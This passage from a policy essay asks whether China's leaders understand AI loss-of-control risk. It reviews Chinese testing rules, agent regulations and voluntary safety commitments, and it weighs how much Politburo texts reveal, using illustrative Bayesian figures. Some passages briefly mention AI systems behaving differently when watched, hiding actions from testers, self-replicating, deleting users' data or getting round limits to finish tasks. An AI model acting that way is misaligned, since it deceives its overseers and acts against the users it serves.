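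Applying the system to frontier models would require at least three changes. Regulators would need to set thresholds at which dangerous capabilities trigger an alarm. They would also need to examine models earlier. China's main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, but a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Finally, regulators would need better tests. Zhang and colleagues concede that safety policies work best against dangers that people can anticipate and measure, and a model that behaves differently when watched does not fit that description.

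Some people inside the system see the difficulty. The *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, describes AI safety as harder to test than traditional cybersecurity and poorly suited to traditional management methods. The emergency ministry has had only a minor role. Its data centre is one of many organisations, including banks, technology companies and research institutes, that helped write TC260's draft guide to AI application security (2026).

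OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. CNCERT warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about its ability to act continuously and make its own decisions. By March, regulators had moved to restrict it in state-owned companies and government agencies. This is the clearest case of the Chinese state acting against an agent that might do what its user didn't want, but it was a small test. The regulators' stated reason was data security, and limiting the use of an office tool is much easier than stopping the release of a valuable frontier model.

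### Is there a binding duty to test for dangerous capabilities?

China legally requires some AI services to be assessed before release. Under the CAC's interim measures of August 2023, a provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment. The provider must show that the service upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably reliable.

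The April 2025 standard, GB/T 45654, turns this into specific checks. The company first documents its training data, its rules for labelling data and its plans for monitoring the service. The model must then pass tests for 31 risks, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Zhang and colleagues write that providers must complete both steps before offering a model to the public.

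These checks almost covered dangerous capabilities. In a February 2024 draft of the requirements, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that copies itself, writes malicious software or helps to make biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues treat that passage as a precedent for tests they want regulators to add, which implies that the current standard doesn't require them. If so, the warning was dropped in the same period that the Central Committee called for AI safety oversight. The drafters may have thought it didn't belong in a standard for ordinary chatbots.

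None of the later measures appears to fill the gap:

- **The Cybersecurity Law** now includes language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, which is close to the plenum's wording. In Zhang and colleagues' account, this language doesn't come with a test that a developer must pass.
- **The incident-reporting measures** apply after something has gone wrong. They require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, as Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, points out. Beijing might therefore learn of a loss of control at a Chinese laboratory long before anyone else did.
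- **The rules on human-like AI services** cover systems that imitate people in conversation. They took effect on 15 July 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom humanlike agents as the date approached. This is a good example of a rule that changes what companies do, but it addresses harm to users.
- **The opinions on agents**, which the CAC issued with other departments on 8 May 2026, set out safety principles and a system for grading agents by risk. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* classify them as a policy document.

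In the second part of the Mondaq article, the lawyers suggest that companies attack their own agents before launch to see whether the agents leak data, use tools without permission or get round limits to finish a task. They present this as good practice and cite no legal duty to run such tests, which strongly suggests they knew of none.

A general AI law could create that duty, but China had not passed one by June 2026, when Zhang and colleagues published their paper. The State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have written a model law under which providers would assess risks before and during deployment. The World Internet Conference's November 2026 review of national rules still contrasts the European Union's comprehensive law with China's "targeted rules" for particular kinds of AI.

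Some testing happens even without a public duty to test. In late 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology evaluated 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often amateurs could get complete attack code from them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but has not published the results. Officials may also give companies instructions in private, as The Economist reported of the industry ministry in 2024. Such tests could be thorough, but outsiders can't check them, and a company could presumably stop whenever officials stopped asking.

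### The China AI Safety and Development Association and company promises

The association has mainly organised voluntary commitments. In December 2024, before the association launched, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the association convened the Shanghai meeting that updated these commitments. Under the new version, which five more companies signed, companies are to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields".

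Zhang and colleagues see a possible reference to catastrophic misuse in that phrase. However, the phrase doesn't name any weapon or capability, so a company could keep the promise by testing for almost anything. A survey by Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, three Chinese companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Eight of the 20 companies that made this promise had broken it, so the failure is not only Chinese.

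The most concrete Chinese framework came from outside the association, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which published it in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks involving cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. A model that crosses a red line could face limits on further development or release. The official documents contain no such thresholds, but developers don't have to follow the framework.

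### The November 2026 report on frontier AI

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is a paper published by an AI committee of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet conference in Wuzhen. The project's leaders are Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors include Xue Lan, Chinese technology companies and several foreign experts. According to an explanatory note, the conclusions do not represent the position of any institution or country, although the title could suggest a government policy paper.

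The writers rank three dangers as most pressing: crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. They regard catastrophic risks as less well understood but potentially very severe. For those risks, they want developers to test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance, and keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system. They also write that there is no rigorous scientific guarantee that superintelligence would remain controllable, and that work leading towards it should proceed cautiously until there is one. The study does not cover military AI.

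One assessment measured how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The countries did best on laws and institutions, where 51% of the ratings fell in the top two grades, compared with 36% for verifying that developers comply. Only six countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. China's pattern of many documents and few checks is therefore common.

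Zeng has made a similar case inside the Party. On 30 September he wrote in Study Times, a newspaper under the Central Party School, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence without assurance that it can be controlled, Colville reports. He told officials that without preparation, an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl was a matter of time. His article and the November study show that people with official standing can argue for strict precautions in public, but not that the leadership has accepted the argument.

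### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing has followed through most on international cooperation. In July 2026, a year after Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. According to the World Internet Conference's summary, the organisation's purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI. That wording does not by itself commit members to test models, report accidents or hold back releases.

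A separate statement from the Shanghai conference's chair deals more with danger. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. All but the international mechanisms repeat Xi's formula from 2025. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports that China also issued three other documents at the conference, on cooperation in AI development, common standards that would let agents work together, and AI ethics. The emphasis matches that of Xi's and Li's speeches to foreigners.

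### Which phrases led to measures?

The dates show which measures came after a phrase, but not whether the phrase caused them. The table therefore lists what followed each phrase, including work that had begun before the phrase appeared.

The plenum gave two instructions on AI. The one on managing generative AI led to, or at least preceded, several binding rules for companies, while the one on safety oversight has produced general language in a law and a lot of guidance. The leaders may care more about content than about safety, but it is also easier to write a test for banned political claims than for an agent that hides its intentions.

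| Phrase from the top | What followed | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the management of generative AI (July 2024) | Labelling measures; security standard; rules on human-like services | Yes, on content and harm to users |
| Establish AI safety oversight (July 2024) | Cybersecurity Law amendments; opinions on agents | Only in general terms; no dedicated system |
| Monitoring, warning and emergency response (April 2025) | Emergency guidelines; incident-reporting measures | Only the reporting of incidents |
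| Hasten laws, application norms and ethics (April 2025) | Rules for particular kinds of AI | In those fields; **no general AI law** |
| AI as an international public good (April 2025) | World AI Cooperation Organization | No; it is an agreement between governments |
| AI always under human control (October 2023, repeated in 2026) | Three versions of the Safety Governance Framework | No |
| Faster progress requires prompter measures against loss of control (July 2026) | Framework 3.0 | No |
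| How should people get along with machines that think? (July 2026) | **None**, apart from a reference in the preface to Framework 3.0 | No |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | **None made public** | Not applicable |

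## How far public texts reveal private understanding

No known measure followed from Xi's question about how people should get along with machines that think, so his words are almost the only evidence of what he had in mind. Outsiders often reason from such words. A readout contains a warning about AI, and they conclude that China's leaders understand the danger. That conclusion depends on four premises:

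1. The published text reflects what the speaker said.
2. What he said reflects Xi's own view, not just his drafters'.
3. Xi's view comes from understanding the subject.
4. The other leaders share it.

Even if each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%. The 80% is illustrative, and some premises are much safer than others.

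### From the text to the leaders' minds

#### Does the text reflect what was said?

Readouts leave out a great deal, and Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, calls them "sanitised". Sometimes the Party publishes the full remarks later. Xi spoke to the Politburo about Marxist political economy in November 2015, but the Party didn't publish the text until August 2020. It had 4,300 characters, which Gore estimates would take Xi nearly half an hour to read aloud. The six paragraphs on AI from April 2025 could summarise a speech just as long.

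The presence of a phrase in a readout is stronger evidence than its absence, because Xinhua is very unlikely to invent a remark by Xi. Xi almost certainly called for monitoring and emergency response in April 2025. He may also have talked about large language models, and an editor may have cut those remarks.

#### Is it Xi's own view?

Gore takes Xi's fondness for obscure classical quotations as a sign of a large team of ghostwriters. Some of the wording on AI probably came from a technical standards committee, and Xi could have read out "inherent and secondary risks" without thinking about the difference between the two.

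But Xi has considerable control over what he says and when. Hart (2021), in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*, judges that Xi probably gives final approval to the topics of study sessions, and he chairs many of the commissions that can propose them. Gore describes him as a leader who wants to control policy to the last detail and who evidently felt better qualified than the invited lecturer to speak about Marxism. Xi's complaint in July 2025 about provinces that all propose AI, computing power and electric cars also sounds more like his own irritation than committee prose.

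It is reasonable, then, to treat his published remarks as views he endorses. But endorsing a sentence takes less thought than writing one, and his confidence about Marxism does not show how well he understands machine learning.

#### Does he understand it?

Anyone can repeat a correct sentence about AI without being able to explain it. But Xi has had better opportunities to learn than most heads of government, including lectures that took months to prepare and meetings with company founders. According to Gore, the standard study session consists of 80 minutes of lecturing followed by 30 minutes of questions and discussion.

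Gore reports two lecturers' accounts of real exchanges. Qin Yaqing, who spoke about world politics in 2004, recalled that Hu Jintao asked the first question, about financial security, and later discussed it further with him alone. Zhang Li, an education researcher, described a heated discussion in 2006 about poverty and teachers in rural schools.

Both come from Hu's time, though, and politicians who have run provinces know rural schools first-hand, while few of them could question a computer scientist from experience. Xi has also tended to speak for much longer than the ten minutes the format allows the chairman, which presumably leaves less time for questions. This premise has the least support of the four, because Xi's published remarks on AI contain few reasons.

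#### Do the other leaders share it?

Readouts report Xi's views but not those of other Politburo members, as China Brief's *The CCP Politburo Holds Its First Collective Study Session for 2020* (2020) illustrates. State media mention the others only to report their loyalty. At Xi's first session as leader, in November 2012, the other six members of the Standing Committee pledged to unite around the Party centre under him. A Politburo member who privately dismissed AI risk would have no reason to reveal it.

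One purpose of the sessions is to build agreement. When the Politburo studied dialectical materialism, a branch of Marxist philosophy, analysts told the South China Morning Post that Xi was using the session to unify members' thinking during a heated debate about China's future. Members leave such a session knowing the official line. That helps outsiders predict what they will do, but it does not show that anyone except Xi could explain the reasons for that line.

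Politburo members occasionally have to say more than usual at study sessions. In January 2018 they studied economic policy on their own and then exchanged views, and nine of them, including Li Qiang and Cai Qi, gave speeches. Both known sessions on AI had an outside lecturer instead.

### What researchers have learned about study sessions

*The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books* (Saunders, 2007) describes how foreign scholars guessed at the leaders' concerns from doubtful, anonymously sourced Hong Kong newspaper stories before Hu Jintao made the study sessions public. Publicising the sessions gave scholars an official list of topics and lecturers, which several studies have analysed.

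Lu (2007), in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo*, examined the first 43 sessions. Of their 87 lecturers, more than half came from research institutes of the government, Party or army, and only 29 from universities. A research team prepared each lecture, and teams sometimes competed to do so. Officials in the Central Committee's General Office, which ran the process, told Chinese reporters that the sessions mattered far more for carrying out policy than for making better decisions. Lu agreed, partly because senior leaders can invite an expert for a private talk whenever they want. She still counted learning among the sessions' purposes, as does Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026), which lists obtaining advice, refining ideas and aligning the Party.

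Gore covered 144 sessions up to October 2020 and concluded that learning had given way to signalling, or even to "political charade". Xi cut the usual number of lecturers from two to one and held some sessions with no lecturer. During his first term, he also brought in 35 speakers who were not scholars.

Gore draws the contrast with Hu too sharply. He writes that scholars gave every lecture in Hu's first term, but Lu's list includes one lecturer from the banking regulator and another from the Party office that dealt with internet communication. The two AI sessions also followed the older pattern, since a professor lectured at each. Gore's criticism probably applies less to them than to sessions on Marxism, where Xi considers himself the authority.

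Hart sorted 151 sessions by subject. Economics and finance fell from 18 of 77 sessions under Hu to 9 of 74 under Xi, while Party affairs rose from 10 to 17. Choi (2024) also compared the two leaders' agendas in *From Hu's Outward-Looking Pragmatism to Xi's Ambitious Nationalist Leninism* and found that each kept his own orientation throughout ten years in power. Session topics therefore seem to be good evidence of what a general secretary cares about.

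Even so, researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same list of session titles. Hart found no sessions on foreign affairs under Hu and six under Xi, while Gore counted eleven on "global issues" under Hu and only four under Xi. Gore let a session count in more than one category, and Hart left out sessions that merely compared China with other countries. Because the titles can support both a rise and a fall in attention to the outside world, they can't establish what the leaders understand about AI, which is a subtler question.

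Hart's study shows that the 2018 session on AI was one of several on particular technologies, which the Politburo began to study under Xi. It came ten months after a session on big data and a year before one on blockchain, and a session on quantum technology followed in 2020. AI therefore received much the same attention in 2018 as blockchain did, so the session alone is weak evidence that the Politburo expected AI to transform civilisation.

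### How well Party texts predict policy

The most systematic test of Party texts as a source covers policy in general. *Reading China* (Chan and Zhong, 2018) uses 1,910,989 articles from the People's Daily, almost everything the newspaper published from 1946 to early 2019. Party leaders control the newspaper closely. Mao removed its editor, Deng Tuo, after Deng chose not to promote some of Mao's speeches in 1957.

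Chan and Zhong trained a program on five years of articles at a time to guess which ones had appeared on the front page. They then gave it the articles from the next three months. If the program suddenly did much worse or much better, the newspaper's priorities had probably changed. They called the size of the change the Policy Change Index:

> PCI = | F1(past five years) − F1(new quarter) |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if most of the articles the program predicts were on the front page really were there, and the program finds most of the real front-page articles. Suppose the program scores 0.70 on articles from the past five years and 0.45 on the new quarter. The index is then the difference, 0.25, which is a reason to look for a new policy.

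The index rose months before four major changes: the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the start of economic reform in 1978, faster reform in 1993 and slower reform in 2004. Chan and Zhong found no major false alarms. But the index did not rise before the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao had planned in secret, or the stimulus package of 2008, which was a response to a sudden crisis. It missed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 altogether; on 4 June the newspaper published only one article about it, barely a hundred words long.

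Four successes in almost seventy years are encouraging but few, and Chan and Zhong tested the method on history they already knew. *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* (Zhong, 2024) reports one forecast made in advance. The index suggested that Beijing would not make substantial concessions in trade talks with Washington, and the talks collapsed two weeks later.

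Study sessions can also precede action without revealing what that action will be. ChinaTalk notes that a July 2023 session on the governance of military affairs came before a purge in which nine generals lost their positions that December.

Inferring leaders' views from public texts works best when the leaders want officials to prepare for something. It fails when the leaders are hiding their plans, as with a secret decision about advanced AI, or don't yet have any, as before a sudden response to an AI disaster.

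Vague wording is a further difficulty, because it may be deliberate. Ang's *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication* divides central directives into three kinds. Black directives clearly state what officials can do, red ones clearly state what they can't, and grey ones leave this open so that officials can experiment. The share of grey directives peaked in 2015, under Xi, according to Oxfam's *How Beijing Commands*, a summary of Ang's research. The Third Plenum's clause on AI oversight seems to be grey. If so, we can infer little from its vagueness about what the leaders knew, since people who understood AI well might still have wanted ministries to try several approaches.

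Newer projects apply such ideas on a larger scale. *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) labels central directives since 1949 by how clear or ambiguous they are. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether language models can recognise a change of policy. Like the People's Daily index, both deal with what the authorities want done. A government can announce a policy clearly and carry it out promptly without its leaders understanding the technology involved.

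### Five tests of a signal

A reader can ask five questions about any statement on AI risk:

- Is the wording new? Someone had to decide to add a new phrase, whereas drafters can copy an old one without thinking about it.
- Where does it appear? A sentence in a plenum decision has to get past more people than one in a speech, and the topics around it help to show what it means.
- Who is the audience? Officials may have to act on what they hear. Foreigners only have to be impressed.
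- What does it cost the speaker? A promise that others can check, or one that slows down a favoured industry, costs more than a general warning.
- What happened next? A rule, a budget or a cancelled product is better evidence than another speech.

New wording can be very informative. Chan and Zhong give the example of the People's Daily, which in February 1977 carried a pledge to uphold whatever Mao had decided. Fifteen months later it published an article arguing that practice was the only test of truth. The change showed that Deng Xiaoping's side was winning, and economic reform began before the end of 1978.

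| Case | Wording | Placement | Audience | Cost | Follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe, reliable and controllable" AI | New to study sessions in 2018; repeated in 2025 | Politburo readouts | Chinese officials | Almost none | Hard to connect with any measure |
| Third Plenum clause on AI safety oversight, 2024 | New in a plenum decision | Public safety section | Chinese officials | Some; sets a task due by 2029 | Guidance and general legal language |
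| Ding Xuexiang on brakes at Davos, 2025 | New image, old idea of balance | One comparison in a speech | Foreign business leaders | Very low | None known |
| No mention of AI in the Fifth Plenum communiqué, 2026 | None | Meeting on Party discipline | Party members | None | Not applicable |

The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" is weak evidence of what China's leaders privately understand about AI. By 2025 it was a set phrase, and repeating it committed nobody to anything. Its continued use shows that the leadership still approves of the idea. Readers would have learned more if Xi had dropped the phrase or replaced "controllable" with a word that could only refer to AI systems escaping control.

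The Third Plenum clause is the best evidence of what the leaders privately think, because it gives the Central Committee's own officials a task, and outsiders can check whether they have completed it. China Media Project took the clause as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. But it also traced the idea of an oversight system to the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so the clause was less new than it seemed. Moving the idea from a diplomatic document into binding instructions was still a real step, and it is evidence that the leaders consider AI safety a matter for the state. It is not evidence that they know how control could fail.

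Ding's comparison does include an argument, that good brakes let a car go faster, but it is otherwise weak evidence of private understanding. He was telling foreign executives something they would be glad to hear, he risked nothing by saying it, and no Chinese agency had to act on it.

The Fifth Plenum communiqué does not mention AI, but an omission is informative only when readers had good reason to expect the subject to come up. The communiqué was about Party discipline, so leaders would have left AI out whether they were deeply worried about it or had never thought about it. The agenda shows that Xi wanted that meeting to deal with discipline, but it does not show that AI was a low priority, because the leadership has plenty of other meetings.

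The absence of a topic from Politburo study sessions does not mean that the leaders are unconcerned about it. In early 2020 the leadership was preoccupied with COVID-19, and the Politburo held no study session until 29 May, as China Brief reports. That session was on the new Civil Code, according to Gore's list.

### How far should a phrase shift belief?

Made-up numbers can show how much evidence a phrase provides. Suppose a reader is 40% confident that China's leaders understand how people could lose control of advanced AI, and Xi then says that AI must always remain under human control. Leaders who understand the risk would very likely say this, perhaps with a 90% chance. But leaders who don't understand it would probably say it too, perhaps with an 80% chance, because the phrase is popular and saying it has no downside.

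Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the reader's new confidence:

> (0.40 × 0.90) ÷ (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.43

The phrase has changed the reader's estimate by only three percentage points. Suppose Beijing blocks the release of a leading Chinese model and explains that the model hid its actions from its testers. Even leaders who understood the risk might not do this, so we can assume a 30% chance that they would. Leaders who didn't understand it would almost never do it for that reason, so we can assume a 3% chance.

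| What the reader observes | Chance if leaders understand | Chance if they don't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi calls for human control of AI | 90% | 80% | 43% |
| Beijing blocks a model that deceived its testers | 30% | 3% | 87% |
| Beijing has not blocked any such model | 70% | 97% | 32% |

*All figures are illustrative. The starting confidence is 40% in each row.*

A sacrifice such as blocking an AI model is stronger evidence of understanding because leaders who understand loss of control are much more likely to make it than leaders who don't. But if the stated reason for blocking the model was that it discussed forbidden politics, the act would tell us little, since leaders who knew nothing about loss of control would be just as likely to block it. The absence of such an act is only weak evidence against understanding, and weaker still if Beijing would have acted in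 secret.

Readers can become overconfident if they treat each speech as new evidence. Ten statements, each as informative as the one in the table, would raise confidence from 40% to about 68% if they were independent. But drafters copy from earlier speeches, so after the first few repetitions, another adds almost no evidence.

### What the provinces repeated

Officials below the Politburo repeated the message of the April 2025 session within days. Lingua Sinica reports that leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong called special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Zhejiang's Party secretary, Wang Hao, promised to build a new computing power system and speed up AI Plus projects. In Chinese politics, such public declarations of loyalty to the Party line are called *biaotai* (表态).

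These echoes are evidence that officials comply, whether or not they understand AI. A provincial secretary would have held the meeting regardless of what they knew about the subject, because failing to hold it would have been risky. Central agencies also echo the study sessions. According to Hart, after a 2020 session on intellectual property, the head of the national intellectual property office led his staff in studying Xi's remarks. Lu regards setting an example for lower officials as one purpose of the sessions, so the echoes show that the sessions work as intended.

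The points officials choose to repeat can still be informative. In the sentence that Lingua Sinica quotes, Wang mentioned computing power and AI Plus but not risk. One sentence may not represent the whole meeting, but the choice suits a province that wants investment. Xi made his complaint about duplicated projects less than three months later. If provincial leaders had understood what he wanted, many had not acted on it.

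### Sincere concern or routine language?

Analysts who think China's top leaders are really concerned about AI risks rely on the texts meant for Chinese officials. In DigiChina's forum on the 2025 session, Scott Singer wrote that supporters of AI safety were still a minority in Chinese technology policy but were gaining influence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou took the word "unprecedented" as a sign of "elevated concern". ChinaTalk went further and concluded that the ideas of safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan clearly resonated with the Party's top leaders. It imagined the leaders thinking in some detail about data, talent and indicators of risk.

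The other camp reads the leaders' public statements as diplomacy or habit. It can cite Xiaomeng Lu's warning about speeches to foreigners, and Helen Toner, who heard mostly familiar language in 2025 and thought the leaders might not be focusing on newer issues in private either. Gore's view of the study sessions as political theatre also supports this reading.

Diplomacy is a good explanation for Ding's remark at Davos but a poor one for the Third Plenum clause, which gives instructions to Chinese officials. The Party knows that foreigners also read its published texts, but a government that only wanted to impress them could have stopped at speeches and international declarations.

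The possibility that the wording was routine is harder to rule out, because the language of monitoring, warning and response was already in use for other dangers. The binding rules that followed the 2025 session mostly cover content, cybersecurity and harm to users, which also fits the routine reading better than Singer's.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because people can sincerely fear something they don't understand. Most people who feared COVID-19 in 2020 could not have explained how a virus copies itself. Xi may likewise worry about losing control of AI because he has heard serious people warn about it, while knowing little about how it would happen. On this reading, the new phrases are general because they express a real but general concern.

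Lu observed that groups in Chinese society cite the choice of study topics as high-level endorsement of their own goals, as campaigners for legal reform did under Hu. Researchers who want more safety testing can cite the 2025 readout in the same way. If ministries accept their interpretation, a phrase that meant little to its drafters could change policy.

### What better evidence would look like

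The full text of Xi's remarks to the April 2025 session would be the most useful further evidence of what he understands. The Party has published such speeches months or years after they were given, and comparing the full text with the readout would show what the editors removed. If Xi gave examples of AI systems deceiving their makers, or explained why he preferred one policy to another, that would be evidence of understanding. A longer version of the same general phrases would support the sceptics. But the Party chooses which speeches to publish and can edit them first, so even a full text might differ from what Xi said.

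Leaked minutes could reveal disagreement that official texts conceal, but they would need careful checking, since whoever leaks a document usually wants something. Joseph Torigian of the Hoover Institution raised this problem when he mentioned the weaponisation of news about China at a discussion summarised in Asia Society's *Event Recap*. Outsiders long depended on Hong Kong stories about Politburo quarrels, which they could not verify.

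Records of decisions would be stronger evidence of what leaders understand than records of speeches, especially if they showed what the leaders gave up. Examples would be an order to halt a valuable training run, with the reasons for it, or a Politburo member's comment on an internal report about a dangerous test result.

The lecturers could also provide some of the missing evidence. People who have addressed the Politburo sometimes talk about it afterwards, as Qin Yaqing did when he recalled Hu's question. If Gao Wen or Zheng Nanning ever describes what the leaders asked him about AI, their questions would show what they had understood and what still puzzled them.
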